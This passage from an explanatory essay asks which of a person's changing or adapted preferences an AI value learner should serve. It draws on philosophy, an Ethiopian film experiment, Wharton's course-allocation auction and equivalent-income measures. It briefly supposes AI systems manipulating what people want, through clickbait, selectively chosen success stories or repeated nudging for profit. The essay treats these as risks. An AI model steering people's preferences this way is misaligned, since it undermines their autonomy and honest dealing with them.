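If preferences change, a designer has to decide which ones the AI should satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a flaw in each.

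| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The AI gains by making wants easier to satisfy |
| Those they end up with | The AI may change them in any way they later approve of |
| Those they start with | The AI may prevent them from changing their minds |
| Those they would have had without the AI | The AI can't help them to form better ones |
| Present ones, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
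| Present ones, if the AI looks only one step ahead | Some manipulation, such as clickbait, pays off at once |
| One version that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version, each at least as well off as without the AI | Doing nothing may be the only permitted action |

If Ana already wants 20 units when the AI meets her, most of these rules would have it serve that want. Using her starting preferences, or the ones she would have had without the AI, doesn't help, because she had adapted before the AI arrived. A designer could declare that the correct version of Ana wants 60, but would then be overruling her.

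The last rule looks better for Ana than its flaw suggests. Receiving 25 units instead of 10 would benefit both the Ana who wants 60 and the Ana who wants 20, who could leave five unused. But the extra units would have to come from Ben and Clara, and a rule for reconciling versions of one person can't be used to decide whether Ben and Clara should give up any units.

Another approach is to combine the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves, a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) cite in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Averaging Ana's old and new wants was a simple version of this. Including her future values is awkward when the AI helps to shape them.

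Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, are more concerned that an AI will hold people to their old values. In their model, a person's values move towards whatever suits their surroundings, while the AI pulls them back towards its record of what they used to value. If the surroundings change at a steady speed v, the person trails behind by

v × (α + λ) / (λ × w),

where α is the strength of the AI's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its record, and w is how quickly people learn from their surroundings. With the model's standard settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the person lags by 40v, twice as far as without the AI's pull. But the gap between the person and the AI's record is always v / λ, however strong the pull, so the AI would seem to understand them just as well. Tomašev and colleagues recommend systems that adjust their influence as conditions change. Their model counts fitting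 in with one's surroundings as success, though, and Ana's trouble is that she has fitted in too well. They accept that resisting society can sometimes be a moral necessity.

Why a person's answers changed may matter more than when they changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that if people work out what they think while making a series of decisions, an AI should follow their later answers. If their answers change because they have stopped considering all the information, it arguably should not. Ana's case fits neither description, since she may have considered everything and still learned to want less.

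*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how an AI may change preferences instead of a rule for choosing among them. The AI should not set people's short-term wants against their deeper commitments, or lead them somewhere they would reject on looking back. It should not add to the factual errors behind their preferences, and when it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. It should also limit how far and how fast it shifts their preferences from how they would otherwise have developed.

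That last limit would stop the system from quickly talking Clara out of her wine, but also from quickly persuading Ana that she could have more, because it applies to the size of a change regardless of its direction. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that comparing people with how they would have developed without the AI is not enough when their existing preferences reflect discrimination or other lasting harm, and that respecting their agency may then require intervening.

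## Films that raised poor farmers' aspirations in Ethiopia

In 2010, a team of economists tried to raise poor people's aspirations by inviting households in a remote part of Ethiopia to watch an hour of film about people like themselves who had worked their way out of poverty. *The Future in Mind* (Bernard, Dercon and colleagues, 2026) reports that five years later these households hoped for more, worked longer and spent more on their children's schooling than households that had been shown no film. The team had given them no money or instructions. If seeing what others have done can undo adaptation, an AI could perhaps help someone like Ana without overruling her, though the viewers in Ethiopia didn't know what the films were for.

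### One hour of film

Most people in Doba, a mountainous district 380 kilometres east of Addis Ababa, live off small farms. When the study began, none of its households owned a television and only 4% had a mobile phone. Five years later, 69% still consumed less than $1.90 per person a day, the international line for extreme poverty at the time.

Bernard and colleagues picked 18 households at random in each of 64 villages and randomly divided them into three groups. The film group saw four 15-minute documentaries in their own language, two about women and two about men. One woman, Teyiba, had built up a flour business, at first carrying the loads on her back. One man, Beshir, had planned and saved for three years to buy a water pump. The films promoted hard work, setting goals and carrying on after setbacks, and nobody in them relied on help that the viewers couldn't also get. The comedy group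 watched an hour of Ethiopian comedy about rural life, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the stories from the effect of a rare outing. The control group only answered surveys.

Both the head of the household and the spouse received tickets, and 98% of people followed their group's assignment. Interviewers who didn't know which group a household belonged to returned after six months and again after five years, when they found 96% of the households. They asked people what income they would like to have, how much they would like their possessions to be worth, and how many years of schooling they would like their oldest child to complete.

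After six months, the film group had nearly twice as much in savings as the control group, whose members had about $24 each on average. It was also spending 17% more on schooling, though not clearly more than the comedy group. By the fifth year the difference in savings had gone, perhaps because people had turned the cash into household goods and better houses. Other differences had grown. (Dollar amounts in the table allow for local prices.)

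| After five years | Control group | Film group compared with control | Film group compared with comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of work per adult per day | 326 | +28 | +19 |
| Yearly spending on schooling | $19 | +$7 | +$6 |
| Children aged 16–20 who had finished primary school, per 100 households | 7 | +9 | +7 |
| Months short of food in the past year | 2.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Value of durable goods | $71 | +$21 | +$22 |
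| Rating of one's own life, from 1 to 10 | 4.8 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

Chance could easily explain the last figure in the right-hand column, but not the others. Spending on food did not change.

Aspirations rose only modestly. After five years, the film group's were 0.12 standard deviations above the control group's, enough to move an average person from the middle of the control group to about its 55th percentile. The rise was half the original gap between the poorest and richest thirds of the sample for schooling, about a third for income and a fifth for possessions. The effects straight after the screening and at six months were smaller and less certain. People may have invested a little, seen results and then aimed higher, but the data are also consistent with a constant effect.

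Nearly all these results rely on what people told interviewers. Viewers might have exaggerated to please the researchers, but if they were trying to look industrious, one would expect them to report more savings and land after five years, and they did not. The comedy group's results slightly weaken the claim that only the content of the films mattered. Its members had 30 minutes less leisure a day than the control group, and the film group had 49 minutes less, so the films themselves may account for only about 19 of the 49 minutes. The researchers registered their plan for the five-year analysis after collecting the data but before analysing them, and the plan did not include the result on finishing primary school.

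Bernard and colleagues are cautious about applying their findings to other places. A single screening may be unusually memorable where people rarely see a screen, and insecurity has kept researchers out of the area since 2018. They consider higher aspirations the most plausible explanation for the changes, but they can't prove it. They found no lasting change in people's patience, perseverance, or belief that they control their own lives.

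### How little did the farmers want?

The people of Doba wanted more than they had. Before the screening, the median household income they hoped for was about $4,500 a year, roughly a third of what an average Ethiopian household of that size would have had in 2020. At the median, their actual income fell 58% short of the income they wanted, which would put their satisfaction somewhere near 0.42 on the scale from 0 to 1 that we used for Ana. Most wanted their oldest child to study beyond secondary school, in a district where men averaged three years of education and women one.

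However, the poorest third of households hoped, on average, for two-thirds as much income as the richest third. An AI that divided $100 between one household from each group in proportion to their hopes would give the poorer one $40. This is a much milder version of Ana's problem, and poverty may not be the only cause of the lower hopes.

A system that measured only satisfaction would have had no reason to show the films. If someone's hopes rise by a tenth while their income stays the same, their satisfaction falls from 0.42 to 0.38. The equal-satisfaction rule would then give the viewers more, but part of it would come from neighbours who had not been given a ticket.

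It is also unclear whether the films uncovered wants that people already had or gave them new ones. Baber's argument left the same doubt about the women who came to demand clean water. The households took up none of the 15 activities from the films that the researchers checked, and they spent more on schooling, which the films hardly mentioned. Both facts suggest that people were pursuing their own aims. But they also worked longer, as the films had encouraged.

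### Four ways to correct a modest want

Suppose a value learner finds signs that Ana asks for 20 units only because she has long gone without. It could estimate what she would want if well informed, and act on that. It could disregard her preference because of how it formed. It could show her more options and ask again, as the films in effect did. Or it could work out with her, over several conversations, what she wants.

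| Procedure | What the system must assume about a good life | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Use informed preferences | What an ideally informed Ana would want is good for the real one | Nobody, since the system never asks |
| Discard suspect preferences | Some influences spoil a preference, and some other figure can stand in for it | Nobody, since Ana's objection may look equally suspect |
| Show options and ask again | The options on show are worth having | Ana, by repeating her answer |
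| Deliberate | A few things, such as health and enough food, are good for almost everyone | Ana, if the system is willing to stop |

The table leaves out Ben and Clara, who can't refuse under any of the four, although they would pay for whatever Ana gains.

### Serving the preferences she would have

The case for informed preferences resembles the case for operating on an unconscious patient who would have agreed. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, the philosopher David Enoch argues that what people would agree to can make a moral difference. He divides autonomy into two values, nonalienation (living in line with one's own deep commitments) and sovereignty (having the last word). If the doctors judge the patient correctly, the operation fits her commitments even though she had no say in it.

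But if the patient wakes up and says no, the doctors can't appeal to what she would have said if better informed. Ana, too, can answer for herself. If the system correctly estimates that she would want 60 units if informed, acting on that estimate may bring her life closer to what she cares about, but it takes the final decision away from her. She could leave units unused if a fund simply handed them out, but not if the system also decided what to spend them on. The estimate may also be no better than her answer, since learning the facts doesn't necessarily undo adaptation.

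### Discarding preferences with a suspect past

In his 1986 essay "Laundering Preferences", the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that a society may screen people's preferences before adding them up. We count preferences out of respect for people, and the same respect can be a reason to leave some out, such as a craving that someone would rather not have. The obvious worry is that whoever does the screening decides which preferences are unacceptable. Goodin answers that people do much of the screening themselves, because a demand they have to defend in public tends to be more considerate than one they make in private. This is much more reassuring about greed and spite than about a widow at Singur, who might well defend two meals a day in public because her society had taught her to.

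Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, accepts Elster's view that adaptation can undermine autonomy but thinks Elster never properly explained why. It can't be enough that the process is unconscious, since hunger and tiredness also give us preferences without our planning them. Colburn argues that adaptation undermines autonomy because it works only while the person is unaware of it. The fox can't go on thinking that the grapes are sour once he sees that he thinks so because they are out of reach, so he has not decided for himself that he doesn't want them. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want less knows why her preferences changed, so Colburn thinks that this can even add to her autonomy.

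In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), the philosopher Donald Bruckner objects that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. In a 2009 article, Bruckner had argued that adaptive preferences are often rational and worth pursuing, and that the test is whether the person would stand by them on reflection. If the fox turns to blackberries and comes to love them, it seems odd to tell him that something was wrong with how he came to enjoy them. Colburn could accept that the blackberries are good for the fox and still say that the fox never made up his own mind about the grapes.

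The hardest case for Bruckner, which Enoch discusses at length, is a woman in a patriarchal society who goes without food so that her husband can eat more than he needs. She wants to do this, approves of wanting it, and would stand by it however long she reflected. Her preference would pass Bruckner's test, though her approval may only show how deep the oppression goes. His best reply is that he is asking only what she has reason to do, given what she wants, and that this need not settle what other people owe her. This is close to Sen's distinction, and it means that even a convincing defence of adaptive preferences would not justify giving Ana only 10 units.

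Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that the woman's preference is less than fully her own because a social order that violated her rights shaped it. The content of the preference isn't the problem, since she might have made the same sacrifice purely out of love in a society that didn't expect it. The injustice also has to shape the preference in the right way. If a kidnapper locks someone in a room with a piano and she learns to love playing, she doesn't love it any less autonomously because of the crime. Enoch thinks autonomy comes in degrees, depending on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played. A person can also make such a preference her own later, perhaps by recognising where it came from and still endorsing it.

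We normally have a reason not to interfere with people's choices, because those choices express what they care about. Enoch concludes that this reason weakens, and may disappear, when injustice has produced the choice. He calls this conclusion dangerous and adds that it gives nobody a reason to interfere. There may be strong practical reasons not to, it is often hard to know how a preference arose, and the woman still has a claim to the last word. He leaves the weight of that claim for later work, so a value learner could use his account to identify Ana's want as suspect, but not to decide whether to act on that suspicion.

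In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) offers a counterexample. A gay man in a violently homophobic society likes to solve his problems alone. He can't defeat homophobia alone, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists. Over time, working with them becomes part of what gives his life meaning. Oppression produced his new preference, but few of us would deny that it is his. Enoch could answer that the man has made the preference his own. That seems right, but the woman who goes hungry may say that she has done the same, and Enoch admits that he can't yet say exactly what making a preference one's own requires.

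Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's account is circular. A society might offer women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and bring up each to want what it offers. Whether that society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether those wants are tainted, but on Enoch's account they are tainted only if the society is oppressive. Enoch can avoid the circle by identifying the injustice without referring to the wants. For example, barring women from most jobs is unfair whether or not they mind. But his test then relies on a theory of rights to identify the injustice, so a system that used the test would need such a theory.

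In a later essay, *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Pettigrew suggests looking at how the pressure worked. Holt never wanted children but has one to escape stigma and a partner's nagging. While looking after the child, Holt starts to see games that once seemed dull as a way of growing close, and comes to want a second child. Pettigrew thinks Holt's consent to the second child counts in full, because the pressure forced Holt to pay attention to something but left Holt free to judge it. Someone who learned to want only what her family wouldn't punish had no such freedom, and someone who grew up hearing that only productive lives have value had no other ideas to draw on. By this standard, an AI could help Ana by giving her access to other ways of thinking, which is roughly what the films did.

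All these tests may identify a bad preference, but they don't supply a better one. If the system drops Ana's 20 units from the calculation, Ben gets 33 units, Clara gets 67 and Ana gets nothing. If it assumes that she wants as much as the average of the other two, she gets a third of the fund, which is more than she would have received when she wanted 60. The choice of replacement matters more than the test, and the history of Ana's preference doesn't determine which replacement to use.

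### Working it out with her

Khader calls her alternative deliberative perfectionism. It is perfectionist because it starts from an idea of what is good for people, and deliberative because the people concerned help define what that means in their lives. An outsider begins with a vague, minimal notion of flourishing that different cultures could share. She presumes that people already want much of what is good for them, and that they will generally want to flourish in this basic sense once conditions improve and they can think it over.

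A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, praises her account of how outsiders go wrong. They mistake a lack of options for a modest want, treat an unfamiliar way of life as a deprived one, and overlook the trade-offs people face. A woman who doesn't insist on a condom may care a great deal about HIV, but also know that she could lose her income and safety if she angers her husband. A value learner that observed only her choice could overlook this trade-off too, and a conversation with her might correct the mistake.

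The presumption could become impossible to disprove. If Ana talks it over and still wants 20 units, the system may decide that she hasn't talked enough. Because it can outlast her, she may eventually say 60 to be left alone. Khader can reply that her own label is only a prediction, which Ana can prove wrong, but this only helps if the system commits beforehand to a point at which it will take Ana's answer as final.

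Khader also admits that some people really don't want to flourish, and that these are hard cases for her view. The review suggests asking whether their preferences harm others by helping oppression continue. A widow who is content with two meals may make it harder for the next widow to ask for three. This would be a non-paternalistic reason to intervene, since it concerns somebody else's good, but it would also hold one woman responsible for a whole custom because of what she is content to eat.

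Khader rejects Enoch and Colburn's view that such preferences lack autonomy, because she thinks saying so would encourage outsiders to disregard the people who hold them. The review objects that a claim can be true even if acting on it is unhelpful, and Enoch likewise separates what is true of a preference from what anyone should say about it. The disagreement may matter less for AI design than it seems, because a system that labels someone's answers as nonautonomous will probably use the label, whatever its designers intended.

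### Changing the offer and changing the choice

Most of these disputes are about whether to trust what Ana chooses. Often we can correct what she is offered without settling that question. *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (Terlazzo 2016) proposes judging the options a person had rather than the one she came to prefer. We can then criticise a society that gives widows two meals a day without saying that any widow has poor judgement.

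Enoch similarly argues that someone who picks the best of several bad options consents to it over the others, but not to having only those options. Jayamma, for instance, agreed to carry bricks but not to being kept out of better-paid work. Taking away her best remaining option would wrong her further, but adding a better one would not.

For Ana, correcting the offer would mean making 25 units available, of which she could use 20 and leave five. Correcting her choice would mean spending the units on medicine because she ought to want it. Only the second is paternalistic, since the first still lets her live exactly as before. To test whether a correction is paternalistic, we can imagine that she says no and ask whether anything then happens to her that she didn't want.

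A better offer may still do harm. Khader discusses women who began to earn money through small loans and then suffered more violence at home. They nominally had more options, but other people's reactions made some of them dangerous. The review's answer is to increase women's incomes and reduce the violence. An AI that controls only the money can't do both, and it would need to ask a woman what her husband is likely to do before concluding that it had empowered her.

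A better offer also doesn't help someone who can't imagine taking it. If Ana has never known anyone like her who used 60 units, she may leave most of a generous offer unused. The films were an attempt to solve this problem, and they changed what people chose.

### Is it steering to choose the examples?

The organisers told people in Doba that they were going to see an entertainment show. The films were meant to change what viewers wanted, for their own benefit but without their agreement, so they were mildly paternalistic. They still passed Colburn's test, because their influence didn't depend on staying hidden. Someone who knows that a film is meant to make them more ambitious can still find it inspiring. The organisers could probably have disclosed the purpose and lost little except some certainty about what caused the results.

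The films told four true stories, all of which ended in success. Suppose that of 100 farmers who try to improve their lives as Beshir did, 20 prosper, 60 end up about where they began and 20 lose money. Four farmers picked at random would all be among those who prospered only about once in 800 tries. Viewers who saw only the four success stories might reasonably conclude that success was likely. Bernard and colleagues looked for signs of false hope, such as less effort or lower wellbeing, and found none. They also found no sign that the films taught people to blame the poor for being poor. After six months, the film group had become slightly more inclined to attribute poverty to people's own conduct, but so had the comedy group.

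An AI could steer people far more effectively than a film. It can choose a different example for each person, record which ones work and come back the next day. In the experiment on emotional support, five minutes of conversation changed whom people wanted to talk to. If such a system profits when people want more, it will show them people like Beshir. If it scores well when they are satisfied, it may choose stories about the peace of mind that comes from wanting little, and in either case all the stories could be true.

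Showing no examples would not be neutral either, because Ana would still have only the examples from her own life. It would be fairer to draw examples at random from people who started where she did, including those who failed, and to tell her why she is seeing them. Developers could also copy the comparison groups from Doba by showing some people examples of ambition, others examples of contented modesty and others something unrelated, then asking them all what they want. If the answers follow the examples, the system has measured its own influence and should be slow to act on them. If most people give similar answers whatever they saw, those answers are better evidence of what they want.

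### What developers tell their models to do

AI developers now publish rules on some of these questions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate requests, but also to avoid paternalism and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. Under it, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on helping users pursue their own goals. It tells the assistant not to steer users to serve its own agenda, including through selective emphasis.

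If Ana asked for help with living on 10 units, a model following the constitution would seem to have more reason to mention that she might want more, and one following the Model Spec would have more reason to help with the budget she had asked about. The difference is one of emphasis, since under both the model should be honest and leave the decision to her. Presenting a film as entertainment to raise her ambitions would be hard to reconcile with either. Under the constitution, it is a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. But a test of what people would endorse on reflection has the same weakness as Bruckner's, because the woman who goes hungry for her husband would also endorse going hungry.

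*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI systems should actively help people to flourish as well as avoid harm. The paper recognises that this could turn into paternalism, especially if a system has hidden values or treats wellbeing as a single score to maximise. As a safeguard, it separates "consented guidance", in which a person authorises the system to hold them to their own longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition". Someone else could choose a system that just follows instructions.

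This works well for a person who wants to drink less and asks for help. It is less clear what it offers Ana, who has no higher goal that conflicts with wanting 20 units and would probably pick the system that follows instructions. Laukkonen and colleagues say that rejecting paternalism doesn't mean satisfying every preference, however inappropriate, but they still let the individuals and communities who hold the goals decide which ones to serve. At Singur, individuals and communities might have disagreed about how much a widow should eat. Even if Ana and her community both authorised the system to aim higher on her behalf, neither could authorise it to take 15 units from Ben and Clara.

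## Dividing resources equally by auction

All the corrections considered so far require somebody to judge how much Ana really wants, or ought to want. In a second 1981 essay, the companion to the one about Louis, Dworkin instead proposes giving people equal resources and letting them decide what they want. This would determine Ana's share without anyone having to interpret her preferences.

### Clamshells on a desert island

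Dworkin imagines shipwreck survivors who want to divide everything on an island equally. They can't make identical bundles if there are fewer cows than people, and even identical bundles can be unfair. Suppose someone trades everything on the island for a huge stock of plovers' eggs and old claret, and hands it out in equal baskets. Nobody has a reason to swap baskets, but a survivor who hates both eggs and claret can reasonably complain.

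Each survivor takes the same number of clamshells and bids for what they want. The auctioneer adjusts the prices until every item has exactly one buyer. The result passes what Dworkin calls the envy test, because nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. Anyone who did could have bought it with their own equal share of clamshells. An *Editors' Note* to the economist Hal Varian's essay on Dworkin credits Varian and Duncan Foley with the idea of an envy-free division.

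Suppose the grapefruit and avocados are auctioned this way. Jones wants only grapefruit, and Smith likes both fruits equally. If grapefruit cost more than avocados, Smith would buy only avocados, and Jones couldn't afford all the grapefruit. The two prices therefore end up equal, and Jones buys the 12 grapefruit and Smith the 12 avocados. Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents liked this division best when the two men differed in taste, but few chose it when the men differed in how much vitamin they absorbed. The auction therefore handles differences in taste roughly as people think it should, but it has to be supplemented to handle differences in need.

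The envy test alone allows many divisions here. If Smith gets the avocados, Jones can have any number of grapefruit from 6 to 12 and neither man would want to swap. Giving both men equal clamshells narrows these to one division, but in other cases even that may not be enough. The lecture notes for Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being Fall 2018* (2018) describe two sets of prices that both pass the test but leave two bidders with very different levels of satisfaction, and Dworkin's theory gives no reason to choose between them.

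### Insurance against blindness and cravings

Equal clamshells don't compensate someone who was born blind. Dworkin asks how much insurance people would buy if they knew their ambitions and all faced the same odds of having a handicap, but didn't know whether they had one. Suppose 100 survivors have 100 clamshells each, and five survivors will turn out to be blind. A policy that pays 40 clamshells costs everyone 2, because 100 × 2 = 5 × 40. If the average survivor would buy this policy, the government should tax everyone 2 clamshells and pay 40 to each blind person.

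The people who buy this imaginary insurance already know their ambitions, so they cannot insure against a love of claret, but they could insure against the unwanted cravings that Dworkin treats as handicaps.

The notes for a later version of the course, Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being Fall 2022* (2022), raise two objections. First, nobody actually bought the policy, so it's unclear how it could turn bad luck into a risk someone chose to take. Second, the average policy might pay too little to house, feed and clothe a disabled person. The payout may also fail the envy test, since a blind survivor with 138 clamshells might still prefer to be sighted with 98.

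In *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* (Williams and Otsuka), Andrew Williams defends insurance against critics who think society should keep paying compensation until the envy disappears. One of his concerns is that compensation shouldn't impose unreasonably high costs on people who are better off. For some disabilities no sum would remove the envy, so a rule that aimed to remove it would set no limit on compensation. Insurance does set a limit, because people who had to pay the premiums themselves would buy only so much cover.

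### Choosing courses at Wharton

The Wharton School, a business school with about 1,700 students, has used a computerised relative of Dworkin's auction to assign courses since 2013. In *Course Match*, Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017) describe how they built it. Students rate each course from 0 to 100 and can add or subtract points for pairs of courses, for instance subtracting points if they want only one of two similar courses. Each student gets a budget of play money. The computer then looks for prices at which every student's favourite affordable timetable fits into the available seats, and gives each student that timetable.

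The budgets can't be exactly equal. If two students with the same tastes and the same budget want the last seat in a course, any price that lets one of them in lets both in. Second-year students therefore get 5,000 tokens plus a random extra of up to 80. In theory this keeps envy small. If one student prefers the timetable of another with nearly the same budget, removing a single course from it would end the envy.

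Finding the prices for spring 2014 took seven servers 48 hours, in which they tried about two million sets of prices. The best sets usually overfill a few courses. The program therefore raises the price of the most overfull course until half of the excess is gone, and repeats this until every course fits its room. It then lets students spend up to 10% more than their budgets, but only on courses that still have empty seats.

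Before 2013, Wharton students bid for courses in an ordinary auction with play money. The table compares the auction's last year with the first year of Course Match. The Gini coefficient here measures inequality in the total price of students' timetables, from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one student has everything). The survey figures are the percentages of students who answered 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale.

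| Measure | Auction, 2012–13 | Course Match, 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-years with none of the 20 most expensive courses, autumn | 32% | 13% |
| Second-years with three or more of them, autumn | 5% | 0% |
| Gini coefficient among second-years, autumn | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Gini coefficient among second-years, spring | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Students satisfied with their timetable | 45% | 64% |
| Students who thought the system fair | 28% | 65% |

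These figures compare different groups of students before and after the change, and the old auction had become unusually unpopular by its final year. The Gini coefficient may also overstate inequality, because a student who loves unpopular courses can get an ideal timetable without spending anything. Still, the improvements are large and consistent. *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024) reports that several business schools have replaced bidding with the same mechanism.

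Students in the same year already had roughly equal budgets under the old auction, so equal budgets can't explain the improvement. But they had to guess the prices, and a student who guessed badly could waste tokens by overbidding for a course, or even end up with no courses. Course Match in effect bids for students once the prices are known, and a value learner could do the same for people in other markets.

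Students also have little to gain by lying. Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, note that in very large markets students do best by rating courses honestly, since one student's ratings hardly affect prices. Ben could double his share under the equal-satisfaction rule by exaggerating, but at Wharton he would have the same number of tokens even if he claimed to adore every course.

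However, somebody still has to decide who should get equal budgets. Wharton gives second-years larger budgets than first-years, which people at business schools regard as natural. A village could run the same software with smaller budgets for widows, if people there regarded that as natural.

### Ana's thirteen spare units

Ana, Ben and Clara share a fund with only one kind of unit, so they have nothing to bid for, and equal purchasing power means 33.3 units each. That satisfies Ana fully, Ben to degree 0.56 and Clara to degree 0.28. Wanting more no longer increases anyone's share, so Ana gets as much as she would if she still wanted 60 units, and Clara gets nothing extra for wanting the most. But Ana has about 13 units she doesn't currently want, while Ben and Clara have less than they want.

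The system could keep the spare units for her. After ten years she would have saved 133, enough to bring her up to 60 units a year for five years if her old wants came back. They might well do so. If her wants moved a fifth of the way each year towards the share she holds, as in the earlier example of repeated divisions, she would want 29 units after five years. The drawback is that Ben and Clara go without units that nobody is using, perhaps for good. Wharton doesn't let students save tokens from one semester to the next, because they would have to plan how much to hold back and could have reasons to misstate what they want. These reasons of convenience seem weak when the person saving has gone short for years.

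It could instead give the spare units to Ben and Clara, who would have 40 each and reach 0.67 and 0.33. Nobody would be less satisfied than before. The division would also pass the envy test, because Ana has no use for more than 20 units and so wouldn't prefer anyone else's share. But her share would then depend on her wants again, and she would get 13 fewer units because her preferences had adapted. An equal budget protects her from this loss, but a division can pass the envy test without giving her one.

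One compromise is to lend Ben and Clara whatever Ana leaves unused each year, as long as everyone starts each year with 33.3 units and Ana can use her full share without giving a reason. Ben and Clara might get used to having 40 units each and resent going back to 33.3, but they would know from the start that the extra was hers. Ana could also give the units away herself, but the system should be careful about suggesting this, since someone who has learned to expect little may give them up too easily.

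The AI would give Ana information she needs to manage her share by telling her once a year that she has units left and what other people in her position have done with theirs. Reminding her every day until she gives in would be steering. The equal budget removes much of the urgency of persuading her, because she loses nothing permanently by saying no.

### What equal shares leave out

Sen objects that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. If Ben has to spend 30 of his units on medicine that the others don't need, an equal share leaves him with about 3 for everything else. Decancq and Neumann (2014), in *Does the Choice of Well-Being Measure Matter Empirically?*, note that Sen called it fetishism to treat resources as well-being, since they are only a means to it. Dworkin's insurance partly answers this objection by paying for medicine. It does less for a widow whose relatives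 decide what she eats, since they could take the payout too. A measure of what she can do would reflect her situation, but it has other difficulties.

Dividing resources equally also leaves people to pay for bad price luck. On the island, where the stock of goods is fixed, unusual tastes are cheap because nobody bids against you. In an economy where goods are manufactured, they are often expensive, as with Paul's photography and the 100 pupils' textbooks. Dworkin thinks prices should count because they measure what other people give up for you to have what you want. That is a good reply for a scarce claret but less convincing for the textbooks, since the pupils aren't taking anything that others want.

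Adaptation can affect what people bid for even when their budgets are equal. A Wharton student who has absorbed the idea that finance is not for women might rate the finance courses low, get the best timetable her budget allows by her own ratings, and envy nobody. Her low ratings would also slightly lower the price of finance seats for everyone else. In a 1987 essay, Dworkin added the condition that people must have been free to form and examine their convictions before the auction starts. A system that people first use as adults may come too late to ensure this.

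### Equivalent income

Equal shares ignore health, and satisfaction depends too much on people's standards. In Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq (2008), in *What good is happiness?*, three economists propose a measure that takes account of the first without relying on the second. A person's equivalent income is the income that, combined with a fixed standard such as good health, they would judge as good as their present situation. If someone has income y and health h, their equivalent income y* is the figure that makes them indifferent between

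(y, h) and (y*, good health).

It equals their income minus the most they would give up to be healthy.

A woman in poor health who earns 100 and would give up 60 of it for good health has an equivalent income of 40, so she counts as worse off than a healthy person who earns 50. A system could estimate her equivalent income without asking her to rate anything. It could ask whether she would rather be healthy on 50 than stay as she is, then try 25 or 75 depending on her answer, and keep halving the range. Five questions would narrow the estimate to within about 3 units.

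This separates Arrow's two cases. The haemophiliac would give up a lot of income to be rid of his illness, so his equivalent income is well below his actual income. The claret drinker is healthy, so his equivalent income is the same as his actual income, however miserable he is without claret. For the same reason, a system that equalised equivalent incomes would not take money from Jack and give it to Jill just because she has higher standards.

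Fleurbaey and colleagues defend the measure as a way of respecting people's own judgement. They compare an average Icelander, who can expect to live to 81 on about $36,500 a year, with an average person in Sierra Leone, who can expect to live to 42 on about $800. Both might report the same satisfaction because each has got used to their circumstances. Yet both would probably prefer the Icelander's life, so calling them equally well off because their ratings match would contradict their shared preference.

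The argument works when adaptation has changed only the standard by which people rate their lives. A widow at Singur who called her health good because she had stopped expecting better might still have given up a great deal to be free of fatigue, and her equivalent income would then be low. But adaptation can also change how much people would give up. The second person in poor health, who also earns 100, has come to terms with it and would give up only 10 to be healthy. Her equivalent income is 90, more than twice the first person's, although they have the same income and illness. If the system had one treatment and gave it to whoever was worse off, the first person would get it.

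The second person could earn 60 and be in worse health than the first, and she would still count as better off as long as she would give up less than 20 for good health. Decancq and Neumann call this one of the hard decisions in measuring well-being. If someone who has less of everything must always count as worse off, we sometimes have to overrule people's own views about what matters. If we use equivalent income, we follow their views and accept the odd result. That seems right for the wheelchair racer, who has built a life in which walking matters less, but wrong for someone who would pay little for good health because she has forgotten what it is like. Fleurbaey and colleagues accept that bad information or questionable customs can distort people's preferences. They reply that satisfaction ratings would be a poor way to correct them, which is true but doesn't solve the problem.

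### Who counts as worst off

The choice of measure makes a large practical difference. Decancq and Neumann used a 2010 survey of 14,027 German adults to find the worst-off 9.2% by each of five measures. The table gives averages for three of the groups.

| | Everyone | Lowest income | Lowest satisfaction | Lowest equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income, adjusted for household size | €1,705 | €619 | €1,317 | €1,125 |
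| Health, from 0 to 100 | 76 | 71 | 58 | 37 |
| Unemployed | 6% | 33% | 17% | 24% |
| Disabled | 16% | 18% | 30% | 59% |
| Age | 54 | 54 | 55 | 63 |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 5.2 |

Only 2% of people were among the worst off by both income and satisfaction, and 0.87% by all five measures. (The other two were an index that weights income, health and employment the same way for everyone, and a measure that accounts for people's attitudes to risk.) If the same people had been worst off by every measure, both figures would have been 9.2%. A system would mostly miss the sickest Germans whether it helped the least satisfied or the poorest.

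Fleurbaey and colleagues found much the same in Russian data for 2000 when they compared the least satisfied fifth of people with the fifth who had the lowest equivalent incomes. The least satisfied spent over 60% more, were in better health, and were 13 years younger on average.

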